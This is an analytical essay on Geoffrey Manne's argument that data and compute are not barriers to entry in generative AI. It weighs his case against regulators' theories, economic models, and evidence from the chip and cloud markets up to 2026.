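# Geoffrey Manne on whether data and compute are barriers to entry in AI

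## The question of entry barriers in AI, and the regulators' answer

Geoffrey Manne is the founder and president of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that applies economics to law and regulation. Since the mid-2010s he has argued against the idea that a firm's store of data shields it from competition. In 2024 he extended the argument to generative AI, first in a February article with Dirk Auer, ICLE's director of competition policy, and then in submissions to competition authorities. In July, Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024) told the US Department of Justice in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* that policymakers' fears about competition in AI "may be unwarranted". The same five authors sent a second set of *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* (2024) to the Japan Fair Trade Commission in November. In both,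 ICLE describes itself as nonprofit and nonpartisan, a description that leaves out who funds its work. The funding is relevant because the dispute concerns some of the richest companies in the world.

Those companies are mainly Google, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. They collected enormous amounts of user data during the last era of the internet, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google also run the largest cloud-computing businesses. In 2023 and 2024, competition authorities in the United States and Europe feared that these incumbents (firms already established in a market) would use their data and computing power to take over AI as well. Manne thinks the authorities misunderstood what keeps rivals out. Who is right depends on how developers make an AI model and, to a surprising degree, on how one defines a barrier to entry.

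### What a foundation model needs

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many uses. The best-known kind are the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers begin with pretraining, in which computers work through a huge body of text, the data. They predict each next word or piece of a word and adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the errors. The processing power this takes, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, is called compute. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, or on people's ratings of its answers. Running the finished model also takes a little compute for each answer.

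Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, a working paper for the Brookings Institution, set out what each stage costs. Pretraining is the large fixed cost. They cite an estimate of over $100 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and a report that Microsoft spent $1.2 billion on a supercomputer to train and run OpenAI's models. These are 2023 prices, and such estimates usually leave out the trial runs before the final one. Fine-tuning costs far less, and generating a single answer costs very little. The customer often supplies the data for fine-tuning; for example, a healthcare provider already has treatment records.

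Vipra and Korinek use an estimate that the public internet held around 100 trillion words. The language model trained on the most data at the time had used fewer than two trillion. Good text is scarcer, and by one forecast developers would run out of professionally edited text by 2024. That would raise the value of private emails, documents and search records, most of which the big platforms hold. Developers can instead generate artificial data or have a model train against itself, but both require more compute, so a shortage of data increases demand for chips. Researchers had also found that a model's performance rises predictably with the compute used to train it, so each better model costs more.

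### Two meanings of "barrier to entry"

Economists have argued for decades over whether a large expense is a barrier to entry. Joe Bain, in *Barriers to New Competition* (1956), counted as a barrier any lasting condition that lets established firms earn high profits without attracting new competitors. George Stigler, in *The Organization of Industry* (1968), defined it more narrowly as a cost that a newcomer has to bear but the established firms did not.

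Suppose firm A spends $1 billion to train a model and, over the model's life, takes in $1.6 billion more than it costs to run, for a profit of $600 million. Firm B could train an equally good model for the same $1 billion, but competition between them would lower prices, and the two firms together would take in only $1.4 billion above their running costs, or $700 million each. B would lose $300 million, so it stays out and A keeps its profit. The training run is a barrier under Bain's definition, because A earns a high profit and no one enters the market, but not under Stigler's, because A paid the same $1 billion that B would have to pay.

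If the chip supplier charges B $1.3 billion for what A got for $1 billion, the extra $300 million is a barrier on either definition. Data is harder to classify. If A trains on messages that its users wrote over twenty years, and B has to buy something comparable, B seems to face a cost that A avoided. A will answer that it spent those twenty years building a service people wanted to use. Manne's objection that the regulators' theory treats successful competition as a barrier is about disputed cases like this one.

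### The case for acting early

The regulators' theory starts with a feedback loop. A search engine records what its users click on, and its engineers use the clicks to improve the results. Better results bring more users, who produce more clicks. Economists call this a data network effect. A newcomer with a cleverer method still starts with no clicks, so its results are worse, few people use it, and it never collects the clicks it needs. Chatbots have a similar loop, since a developer can train on conversations with users, and OpenAI tells its users that it may do so.

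The advantage also extends to other markets. A company with a popular email or video service has data it can use to train a model, and it already reaches people who might use that model. Competition lawyers call this leveraging, which means using strength in one market to gain power in another. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) raised this concern in an October 2023 comment to the US Copyright Office, which Manne and colleagues quote at length. It said AI's growing importance may "further lock in the market dominance of large incumbent technology firms", because these firms control both the computing power and the training data that others need, and may have an incentive to use that control unlawfully. Jonathan Kanter, then head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, made the same argument at a Stanford workshop in May 2024. In *Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Kanter Delivers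 Remarks*, he said that AI's need for data and computing power can favour firms that are already dominant, and that network effects may let them control the new markets too. Several authorities had already used similar reasoning to stop some platforms from buying smaller firms in neighbouring markets, citing the data those firms would bring.

A startup that wants to train a model usually has to rent computing capacity, and some of the cloud companies that provide it also sell models of their own. Such a company could charge the startup more, serve it last, or ask for a stake in it in return for capacity. Economists call it input foreclosure when a company denies rivals something they need or supplies it on worse terms. This is the part of the theory that fits even Stigler's definition, because the startup would bear a cost that the cloud owner does not. The Japanese authority discusses this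 concern in its 2024 paper on chips, data and talent, as does the FTC in its study of partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers.

The theory's urgency came from a belief that regulators had to act early. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 until early 2025, thought her predecessors had waited too long to act on the platforms of Web 2.0, the era of social media and user-generated content. "We are still reeling" from the resulting concentration, she told the *Financial Times* in early 2024, in a remark Manne and colleagues quote, and she did not want to repeat the missteps with AI. In *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan at RemedyFest*, she said that present decisions would determine whether a handful of dominant firms came to control the technology. The reasoning is that once users, data and outside developers have gathered around one company, a court cannot easily move them to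 another.

The history that Khan and Kanter cite only partly supports this last step. Kanter named Standard Oil, AT&T and Microsoft. *Lina Khan says that decades-old lessons from IBM could guide the way* (Bove, 2023) describes a May 2023 essay in which Khan named IBM and AT&T. In each case the government acted against a company that was already dominant, and by Khan's and Kanter's own account the market opened up afterwards. Bove mentions a study that credits the AT&T break-up with a 19% rise in telecommunications patenting between 1981 and 1990. Late action can therefore work. It is slow and expensive (the IBM case ran for thirteen years), which is a good reason to prefer early action but doesn't show that concentration is irreversible.

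The authorities put all this together on 23 July 2024. Vestager, Cardell and colleagues (2024), in *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products*, signed for four agencies: Margrethe Vestager for the European Commission, Sarah Cardell for the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Kanter for the Justice Department and Khan for the FTC. They listed three risks to competition:

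- A small number of companies may control the key inputs, which are specialised chips, large amounts of compute, data at scale and technical expertise, and may exploit the bottlenecks.
- Large digital firms may extend their existing market power into AI, or use it to protect themselves from AI, partly by controlling the channels through which AI services reach people.
- Partnerships and investments may let major firms undermine or co-opt the companies that threaten them.

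The four authorities promised to use their powers before such harms became "entrenched or irreversible", and recommended fair dealing, products that work with one another, and real choice for customers. They said each would keep making its own decisions. Nearly every sentence about harm contains "may" or "could", and the statement contains no finding against any company.

The data loop is also a smaller part of the joint statement than Manne's choice of target might suggest. The signatories mention "feedback and network effects" once, as something that could raise barriers to entry, and data is one of four inputs. Chips, distribution and deals between companies take up far more of the text. Even a complete refutation of the data loop would leave most of the statement unanswered.

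The authorities also considered how newcomers can enter the market. At Kanter's workshop, the computer scientist Percy Liang discussed models that developers release for others to download. According to a U.S. Department of Justice summary, he explained how platforms built on such models can help newcomers enter.

### The natural-monopoly argument

Vipra and Korinek raise a similar concern without assuming that anyone misbehaves. They claim that the most capable foundation models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more.

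If a model costs F to train and c to run for each user, the average cost of serving q users is F/q + c. With a training bill of $1 billion and 100 million users, training comes to $10 a user. If two firms each train such a model and split those users evenly, it comes to $20. A firm with more users than its rival can therefore charge less and still cover its costs. This advantage is greater for a general-purpose model, because the same system can plan a holiday and find errors in code, so one training bill can be spread over many industries. Vipra and Korinek add that few people can build the best models and most of them already work for the leading firms, so a newcomer has to pay extra to hire them. They note that a single producer would be ideal for efficiency alone, since training several models for the same tasks duplicates the expense. But that producer would have a great deal of power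 over prices.

Vipra and Korinek's argument is about barriers in Bain's sense. Stigler could accept all their arithmetic and still deny that there was a barrier, as long as every firm faced the same training costs. They also give little weight to the data loop, which is the regulators' starting point, and judge the network effects of foundation models "relatively minor" next to the economies of scale. Manne could therefore be right about the loop without refuting the fullest economic case on the regulators' side.

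The paper makes a weaker claim than the phrase "natural monopoly" suggests. It predicts one leader or a small group at the frontier, with intense competition behind. It argues that compute costs in 2023 were too low to keep competitors out for long, and that the serious barrier would come with the next, larger generations of models. It cites a projection that the compute for a single training run will cost more than US GDP by 2036, which is better read as a sign that the trend cannot continue than as a forecast. The paper also assumes that the technology was advancing fairly slowly, so a leader would have to defend its position by spending heavily on products, marketing and distribution. Progress has since been much faster. The paper predicts that in that case only incumbents that invested even more, including in research, would keep a lasting lead.

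Vipra and Korinek's recommendations are closer to the regulation of an electricity company than to a break-up. They want authorities to stop leading developers from pricing below cost to drive out rivals or from extending their power into the businesses that use their models, and they want regulators to set standards of quality and access. Brookings discloses that it receives money from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, though these are probably not the recommendations those donors would have wanted.

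### Where the authorities stand in 2026

Khan, Kanter and Vestager have all left office since they signed the joint statement. The present chairman of the FTC, Andrew Ferguson, also talks about barriers to entry, but he means barriers created by law. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that in a speech on 15 September he gave his personal opinion that AI companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption are "asking for barriers to entry". A week earlier Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, had called for rivals to be allowed to slow development together on safety grounds, though Ferguson did not name the company. The incumbents who would benefit from such legal barriers now include AI developers that did not exist in the days of Web 2.0. The rest of the administration seems to share Ferguson's suspicion,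 to judge by Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

It is harder to say who holds a view at the Justice Department, because the leadership of its Antitrust Division has been changing. In June, Godoy (2026) reported in *Trump to tap telecom regulatory lawyer as DOJ antitrust head* that the division's acting head was planning to leave and that President Trump was expected to nominate Adam Candeub, a lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission. Stanley Woodward, a more senior official, took over direct oversight of the division without an announcement, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. Candeub had his Senate hearing on 5 August. Mallon (2026), in *Trump's antitrust pointman could reshape Big Tech cases against Google and Apple*, calls him a leading critic of Big Tech and of Section 230, the law that shields websites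 from liability for what their users post. That makes him an opponent of the incumbents, though his criticism of Section 230 is a different complaint from Kanter's.

The change of tone is smaller in Europe. The current EU antitrust chief has said that competition among AI companies reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. That view fits the aims of the joint statement but does not commit the EU to the statement's theory of data. In Britain, the statement is still on the government's website as guidance, though this is weak evidence of what the CMA thinks now.

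Khan herself has kept most of her view. In a July 2026 conversation published as *Lina Khan on AI and More* (Krugman, 2026), she described AI as a stack of layers, from chips and cloud computing up to models and the applications built on them, and argued that a company with a monopoly in one layer can extend its power to the others. She said Google, for example, had gained share by promoting its AI services through its Chrome browser and its search engine. She also said that companies selling computing time have a conflict of interest, because they have little reason to want models that need less of it. But she now sees "some new openings" for competition, which she credits partly to open models, which other companies can build on. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had prompted her to write about this in early 2025 with a model that rivalled the American ones and used computing power much more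 efficiently.

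## Manne's argument that data does not keep rivals out

Manne developed his case against the data loop for search engines and social networks, years before ChatGPT. Most of it appears in *Debunking the Myth of a Data Barrier to Entry for Online Services*, a March 2015 post on the blog Truth on the Market that he wrote with his ICLE colleague Ben Sperry. They were responding to Nathan Newman and Allen Grunes, two critics of Google who had argued that Google's and Facebook's data kept out search engines and social networks with better privacy.

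### Users first, data later

Manne and Sperry thought that companies get data by attracting users, and that the critics had this backwards. Uber, Lyft and Sidecar had no customer data when they took on taxi companies that did. They built apps that people wanted to use and collected data afterwards. Twitter, LinkedIn and Facebook also started with little or no data, while Google+ never caught up with Facebook despite all that Google knew about its users. Manne and Sperry also rejected the popular comparison of data with oil. If Exxon pumps a barrel of oil, BP can't have it, but Facebook can learn a person's birthday whether or not Google knows it. They added that people could leave a service with a click, as MySpace's users had done when they moved to Facebook.

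These examples show that a newcomer can beat companies that hold more data. They are weaker evidence about the loop, because the taxi companies hardly used their records to improve their rides. A new ride-hailing app competing with Uber would have faced the loop. Sidecar, one of Uber's competitors, closed at the end of 2015, though a lack of money and drivers probably hurt it more than a lack of data. A list of successful newcomers also leaves out those who looked at Google's position and decided not to compete. Robert Mahnke, then a competition lawyer at eBay, replied in *Big Data as a Barrier to Entry* (2015) that data can be a barrier and that this was already "well established".

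In a January 2019 comment to the FTC, ICLE (2019) added Stigler's narrow definition of a barrier and called data more a by-product of running a platform than a critical input for building one. These points are in tension, because a by-product costs the incumbent little, so a newcomer who has to buy similar data faces a barrier even in Stigler's sense. ICLE would presumably answer that the newcomer doesn't have to buy data, since it will generate its own once it has users.

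Manne and Auer (2021), in *Antitrust Dystopia and Antitrust Nostalgia*, compared the fear of Big Tech to dystopian novels, whose authors tend to underestimate the benefits of the technology they fear. They also reviewed the empirical literature and concluded that claims of "extreme" returns to scale in the technology sector were greatly exaggerated. Data in particular did not seem to bring increasing returns. This became the main empirical support for their writing on AI.

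### The 2024 article

Manne and Auer (2024) argued in *From Data Myths to Data Reality* that if the regulators' theory were right, Google and Meta should have led in generative AI. Both had worked on AI for about a decade. Meta arguably had the world's largest collection of real chats, and both had enormous stores of images and video. But the first great success came from OpenAI, which few people had heard of, and the leading image generators in August 2023 were Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's Dall-E.

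Manne and Auer's figures for chatbots are now out of date. ChatGPT had an estimated 60% of the market in late 2023. It had reached 100 million users in about two months, more than four times faster than the previous record holder, TikTok. In April 2023 it had 206.7 million unique visitors, while Bard, the Google chatbot that later became Gemini, had 19.5 million. In January 2024, Google Trends showed nine times as many searches for ChatGPT as for Bard worldwide, and 14 times as many in the United States. Google had only released Bard in March 2023, so the April comparison came soon after its launch. The traffic report that Manne and Auer cite for that comparison carried the headline that Bard had risen 187% in May while ChatGPT's growth flattened.

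Manne and Auer explain OpenAI's lead by its engineering. Google overtook Yahoo with far fewer users and far less data, they point out, because its PageRank algorithm ranked pages better. They draw five lessons:

1. Data can be very valuable, but past some point more of it helps less, so having enough matters more than having the most.
2. A company's ability to generate valuable information does not depend on how many users it has or how much data it already holds.
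3. The most important datasets are not always private property.
4. Technical progress and engineering decisions affect that ability far more than the amount of data a company owns.
5. How a company uses data arguably matters more than what data it has, or how much.

The second lesson is too strong, since a search engine without users has no clicks to learn from. The fourth and fifth treat engineering and data as alternatives when they often work together. Manne and Auer credit TikTok's rise to its "clever algorithm", but that algorithm learns from what people watch. In *Is knowledge power*, by contrast, the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright say that TikTok's data and recommendation engine are arguably the main reason for its success, and that a rival would struggle to find a substitute for the data.

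Manne and Auer said they could not tell whether the startups' success would last, and that OpenAI's most serious competition might come from the incumbents. Authorities that held Google or Meta back could therefore end up protecting OpenAI.

### Can competition be a barrier to itself?

The article also argues that if data is a barrier to entry because companies use it to improve their products or make them cheaper, then every improvement and price cut is a barrier too. By that reasoning, competition itself would be a barrier to entry, and companies would have to hold back so that weaker rivals could survive.

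This is a good reply to anyone who wants to punish a company for improving its product, but a lawful advantage can still keep rivals out, and authorities sometimes need to know whether it does. When two of the three companies in a market want to merge, for example, the danger to competition depends on whether a new company is likely to replace the one that disappears. The Justice Department's complaint against Google over search, which Manne and Auer quote, alleges that Google's anticompetitive practices denied rivals the scale they needed to improve. It does not treat Google's improvement of its own product as the offence.

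Manne and Auer have a stronger case when they say that regulators had little evidence. The Furman Report, a 2019 review of digital competition for the British government, cites only two empirical studies in its section on incumbents' data advantage, and the two contradict each other. The report still concludes that data may give an incumbent an "unmatchable" advantage, and it is fair to criticize the confidence of that conclusion. But a shortage of studies doesn't show that the advantage is small, and Manne and Auer sometimes write as if it did.

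### Hagiu and Wright's model

The theoretical work that Manne and Auer rely on most supports them more in some places than in others. Hagiu and Wright's *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (2020, a draft of an article published in 2023) models two companies that compete on price in every period. A product is worth s + f(N) to a user, where s is its value without any learning and f(N) is the value the company has added by learning from the customers of N earlier periods. Whichever company makes the better offer gets all the customers in that period, and all their data.

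Suppose the incumbent's service is worth $10 a year to each user for its design, plus $4 for what the company has learned from data, and it has nothing more to learn. A newcomer has a better design, worth $12, and would also gain $4 from one year's data, but it has none yet. Users are therefore comparing $14 with $12, but the newcomer can still win them by charging $2 less than its costs for a year. After that, its service is worth $16 against $14, so it can charge $2 more than its costs every year, and a reasonably patient company will accept the first year's loss. In the basic version of the model, the company that creates more value in the long run always wins, even if it starts with less data, which is close to what Manne believes.

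However, the result depends on prices. Hagiu and Wright note that if both services have to be free, the newcomer can't undercut the incumbent. Users compare $14 with $12 and stay where they are, so the better design never gets the data it needs. Search engines are free, and so are the basic versions of most chatbots. A newcomer could offer a better free version than the incumbent does, for example by including a better model, but that works only if the incumbent doesn't match it.

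The model also separates two kinds of learning. Google Maps learns across users, because each driver's journey improves the traffic predictions for everyone. A smart thermostat learns within one user, because it adapts to a single household. Learning within a user doesn't help attract new customers, but it makes existing ones reluctant to leave. When a product has both kinds, people want to choose the one others will choose, because they may use it for a long time and its improvement depends on its other users. Everyone may then stay with the incumbent because they expect everyone else to. Hagiu and Wright think Google search probably has a real network effect of this kind, even though users can easily switch to Bing. This is a problem for the 2015 post's claim that competition is a click away. A chatbot also has both kinds of learning if it remembers a user's past conversations and its developer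 trains on everyone's.

Manne and Auer also read into the model the possibility that a company could use data from one market to win another. In their draft, Hagiu and Wright call this "an issue we do not consider", so the model cannot settle the dispute about leveraging. Hagiu and Wright's informal opinion is closer to Manne's. In *Is knowledge power* they describe x.ai, a company whose software arranged meetings by email. Google's data from Gmail and Google Calendar seemed to give it an overwhelming advantage, but x.ai's founder said that Google had no useful data, because nobody in those emails was negotiating with a machine. A similar mismatch may explain why Meta's chats did so little for its chatbot, since friends talking to each other don't sound much like a person asking an assistant for help.

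Hagiu and Wright (2021), in *Data-enabled learning*, also expect data to protect a company less than an ordinary network effect does, because a company short of data can often buy some or write a better algorithm. A new social network has to attract people's friends and can't buy them.

Manne and Auer cite the same research against forcing incumbents to share data, but it supports their case less than they suggest. In the published version, sharing helps consumers when one company is far ahead and can hurt them when the two are close. A close second has good reason to offer low prices now, because it can learn from the customers it wins. If it expects to get the leader's data anyway, it has less reason to offer them, and the leader can then charge more too. A company that is far behind would not have offered such prices, so consumers lose nothing from sharing and gain a stronger competitor.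 Regulators propose data sharing mainly for markets with a dominant company, where sharing helps consumers in the model. In the 2020 draft, sharing never reduces total welfare, the combined gains of companies and consumers, even when consumers lose.

### An illustration of diminishing returns

The first of the five lessons has the most supporting evidence. Manne and Auer quote the economist Catherine Tucker, who found little sign of economies of scale in digital data where one would expect them. An example with invented numbers can help show how much follows from diminishing returns. Suppose a product's quality score is 10 × log₁₀ D, where D is the number of user interactions its developer has learned from. Every tenfold increase in data adds ten points, so each further interaction adds less than the one before.

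| | Leader's data | Rival's data | Leader's score | Rival's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 billion | 100 million | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Each adds 900 million | 1.9 billion | 1 billion | 92.8 | 90 | 2.8 |
| Each grows tenfold instead | 10 billion | 1 billion | 100 | 90 | 10 |

When each company adds 900 million interactions, diminishing returns work as Manne and Auer describe. The leader is still 900 million ahead, but that lead is now worth 2.8 points instead of ten. The rival can only narrow the gap this way if it collects new data as fast as the leader. A company with ten times the users will normally collect about ten times the data, so the gap stays at ten points however much data both companies have.

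Even a 2.8-point lead may matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on how much users' tastes differ. If both products are free and users all judge them by the same score, everyone picks the leader. In practice tastes differ. Suppose the rival's keenest fans would leave it only for a product 20 points better, the leader's keenest fans are equally loyal, and everyone else is spread evenly between them. A lead of 2.8 points then gives the leader 57% of users. If old data goes stale, so that quality depends only on each company's latest users, the lead falls to 1.2 points in the next round and the companies drift towards equal shares. If tastes instead differ by only five points in each direction, the same lead gives the leader 78% of users and grows to 5.5 points in the next round, and the rival loses everyone. Returns to data diminish at the same rate in both cases, so predicting who survives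 also requires knowing how much users differ and how easily they switch.

A product's value may also rise more steeply than its accuracy. Hagiu and Wright give the example of driver-assistance systems, where going from 90% to 99% accuracy takes much more data than reaching 90% did, but is worth far more because lives depend on it. The same is true to a lesser degree of unusual search queries, while a slightly worse film recommendation matters little.

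### The data OpenAI has gathered since

OpenAI's success shows that a company could enter this market in 2022 without owning a big platform, but it is much weaker evidence about entry into the market OpenAI then created. Since 2022, hundreds of millions of people have told OpenAI what they want and whether they got it, and a newcomer today has to compete with whatever it has learned from them. Manne and Auer describe data as a consequence of building a valuable platform, not a cause. Even if that is right about the first year, the data can later help make the platform more valuable, which is how the feedback loop is supposed to work.

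The loop may be weaker for chatbots than for search. Hagiu and Wright point out that data protects a company less when rivals can see the resulting improvements and copy them. Anyone can train another model on a chatbot's answers, a technique called distillation. A fair test would compare two otherwise identical models, one of which had learned from years of user conversations. We can't infer the result of that test from ChatGPT's early lead over Bard.

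### Where a newcomer can get data

Manne and Auer argue that important data is often public, and write that companies like OpenAI rely largely on public datasets "such as GSM8K" to train their language models. GSM8K is a bad example because it is a small set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems, which OpenAI released in 2021 and researchers mostly use to test how well a model reasons. At a generous 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each problem and its solution, it comes to 1.7 million tokens. Abbott and Marar write in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* that Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, almost nine million times as many. Manne and Auer's broader claim still holds, since developers built the early language models largely from web pages that anyone could collect.

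Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, and Satya Marar both work at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. Their 2026 article relies on Manne and Auer and extends the argument to the worry that public data is running out. Abbott and Marar say a newcomer can raise money and buy data, because owners do better by selling to many developers than to one. They say a newcomer can also manage with less data if it is varied. For example, they argue that a facial-recognition system for a large American city will work better with 100,000 varied faces than with a million faces of a single race or sex. They add that a newcomer can use a model to generate synthetic data, though they accept that such data inherits the flaws of the original and that a model trained on too much of it gets worse.

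They call an entry cost a barrier only if it leaves consumers worse off than intervention would. On that definition, nobody can say whether data is a barrier without first deciding whether regulation would work, which is also disputed. Some of their evidence is also weak. They say that xAI trained its Grok model entirely on data publicly available on the web, but the source they cite mentions the social network X, which belongs to the same group. Abbott, writing alone in *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance* (2026), adds that on some benchmarks the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones fell from 8.04% to 1.70% in about a year, ending in February 2025. He argues that if data were decisive, the gap should have grown or held steady. But Meta was one of the main developers of open-weight models, and it has as much user data as almost anyone.

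In *Layered Data, Layered Power*, Courtney Radsch (2026) argues that this debate is about the wrong thing. Radsch, who works at the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, thinks power now lies less in the data a company has stored than in its control over who gets new data, and on what terms. Website owners fear that if they refuse to let Google use their pages for AI, they will lose their place in its search results. Reddit blocked other search engines from its pages after making a deal with Google. Radsch does not think synthetic data solves the problem, because producing it requires a good model, and good models have depended on large amounts of real data. This objection is weaker if a newcomer can download someone else's good model.

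Radsch disagrees most directly with Abbott and Marar about social media. Abbott and Marar write that anyone can scrape the public posts Meta uses for training. Radsch describes platforms that train on the material they host but forbid outsiders to do the same. X has restricted access to its posts, and Google has told other companies that training on YouTube videos breaks its terms. Radsch's argument is stronger on this point, because being able to see a post does not give a company permission to use it. Her examples are good evidence that platforms control access to data, but she does not measure how much worse a model becomes without that data.

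She also concedes that licensed data is unlikely to decide the competition as long as exclusive rights for one AI developer remain "extraordinarily rare", as they were in the licensing deals she could examine. Reddit sold its data to both Google and OpenAI, in deals she puts at $60 million. That is a lot for a small startup but very little for a company that can raise billions. No such market exists for people's conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenAI has little reason to license them to a competitor.

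## Manne's argument on chips, scale and partnerships

Even if Manne is right about data, a new AI company still has to find chips and pay for them. His February 2024 article with Auer says little about this, and the July comments to the US Justice Department have no section on chips. In June, Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024) told Canada's Competition Bureau in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics and the Macdonald-Laurier Institute* that worries about mergers involving suppliers of chips and cloud computing were "theoretical". The fullest answer, about a page long, is in the November 2024 comments to the Japan Fair Trade Commission.

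### Nvidia's share of the chip market

The Japanese commission had estimated that Nvidia held about 80% of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most developers train their models. Manne and colleagues replied that AMD and Intel also make AI chips, though they admitted that Intel was behind. An article they cite reported that Intel would miss its target of $500 million in AI chip sales. AMD sold more than $5 billion of AI chips in 2024, but Nvidia sold about $102 billion of computing hardware for data centres in its financial year to January 2025. That gives Nvidia roughly 95% of the three companies' sales. In October 2025 AMD won a very large order from OpenAI. Large buyers want a second supplier, but AMD also had to give OpenAI the right to acquire up to about a tenth of its shares.

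Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design their own AI chips. Manne and colleagues argue that Nvidia's share could be much lower than 80% if one counted every processor that can do the work. If the other chips did a quarter as much work as all GPUs together, Nvidia's 80% share of GPUs would be a 64% share of the whole. To bring it down to 50%, they would have to do 60% as much. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) have since become a serious alternative. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of them, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. This is good evidence for Manne's argument. The argument is weaker when they also count ordinary central processors, which are far too slow to train a large language model.

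However, startups have mostly had to rent TPUs from Google, which sells competing models. Counting Google's chips makes Nvidia look weaker and the big cloud companies look stronger, and the Japanese commission was worried about both.

Manne and colleagues also expect that if Nvidia raised its prices, companies that make other chips would switch to AI chips. They point out that Nvidia started with video games. But Nvidia's own move was slow. In 2007 it released CUDA, the software that lets programmers use its graphics chips for other calculations, and data centres only overtook games as its largest business in the year to January 2023. Its prices have also been high for some time. In the year to January 2025 it kept about 75 cents of every dollar of sales after the cost of making its products. Competitors have responded, but not fast enough to remove those profits.

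CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, is one reason it can be hard to switch from Nvidia's chips, and Manne and colleagues don't discuss it. Programmers have spent almost two decades writing AI software for Nvidia's chips, and a developer that switches has to rewrite or adapt some of it. Anthropic can afford the engineers to do this and uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. A small startup may find it cheaper to pay Nvidia's prices.

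Another reason is manufacturing. A company that designs a new chip doesn't need its own factory, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make the chip. But TSMC also makes AI chips for Nvidia, AMD and Google. (Manne and colleagues write that Google manufactures its TPUs, but Google only designs them.) The processor then needs advanced packaging, which joins it to fast memory, and there isn't enough capacity for that either. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency listed packaging and memory among the shortages holding back new data centres, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. While these shortages last, a company with a new chip design competes with Nvidia for some of the same factory capacity, so higher prices bring less new supply than Manne's argument suggests.

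### Would Nvidia refuse to sell?

The last reply is that Nvidia has no reason to keep its chips from AI developers, since it would lose their business. The law professor Jonathan Barnett explains the theory behind this kind of argument in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026). Chicago school scholars developed the theory from the 1950s on. Suppose customers will pay $100 for an AI service that needs one unit of computing and has $40 in other costs. A company with a monopoly on computing can charge $60 for the unit and collect all the profit without offering a service itself. If it drove out the service companies and replaced them, it would still make only $60.

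Barnett accepts that the theory has exceptions. In the 1990s Microsoft made it hard for Netscape to distribute its web browser, in order to protect an existing Windows monopoly that the browser threatened. Barnett calls this a coherent theory of harm. Nvidia has less reason to behave this way towards AI developers, because it needs customers who don't design their own chips. A cloud company has more reason if a startup's chatbot threatens its search engine or office software. Manne and colleagues quote the commission's remark that a few companies dominate cloud computing, but their replies are about chips.

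Their argument about lost revenue also assumes that Nvidia has chips to spare. In a shortage, Nvidia can turn one customer away and sell the same chips to another without losing revenue. It could use the shortage to reward customers who don't buy from AMD, for example.

Newer cloud companies give startups another source of computing capacity. Barnett mentions that CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, signed an $11.9 billion contract with OpenAI in March 2025. But Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. Nvidia owns part of CoreWeave and agreed in September 2025 to buy up to $6.3 billion of any computing capacity CoreWeave couldn't sell. Nvidia's support fits Manne's view that it wants more customers, but it also means the best-known new cloud company grew with help from two incumbents.

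### The cost of staying at the frontier

Manne and colleagues wrote little about the cost of capital, and said the choice between debt and equity was "beyond our area of expertise". Anthropic later disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing of 2 November 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic also made an operating loss in the quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

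The $895 billion is closer to the price of staying among the leaders than to the price of entry, since Anthropic started in 2021 with far less. It also shows that a five-year-old company can persuade suppliers to sign contracts on this scale, which supports Manne's argument. But a newcomer in 2026 has to catch up with companies that spend this much and have already reserved a lot of the capacity it would need.

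A startup also pays more for capital. Google can fund data centres from its advertising profits, while a startup has to convince investors who know it may fail. If capital costs Google 5% a year and the startup 12%, a $10 billion data centre costs the startup $700 million more each year. Under Stigler's narrow definition, this extra cost isn't a barrier to entry if Google paid a similar rate when it was young and risky, but the startup still has to pay it.

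Manne's later work on chip factories suggests how he might answer. *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, a November 2025 ICLE white paper by Manne, Brian Albrecht, David Teece and Mario Zúñiga, is about an industry where the costs of competing keep rising. It relies on Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, and Rock's law, under which the cost of a new factory doubles every four. Over 12 years, a factory would become eight times as expensive, but each chip would have 64 times as many transistors. If the factory made as many chips as before, its cost per transistor would fall by seven-eighths. Customers can therefore do very well even as fewer companies can afford to enter the industry.

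In the paper's press release, ICLE's *Report Shows Traditional Competition Metrics Misguided for Semiconductor Industry* (2025), Manne describes the leaders' high profits as "entrepreneurial returns necessary to justify and fund the next round of innovation". He thinks companies compete to become the next leader, and that a large market share at a given time is a poor measure of how hard they are competing. Intel lost its manufacturing lead to TSMC, which supports his view. But only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still try to make the most advanced chips. An advanced factory now costs $10–20 billion or more, and ICLE says a company that falls one step behind can lose its customers for years. Competition among the three can be intense without making it easier for a fourth company to enter.

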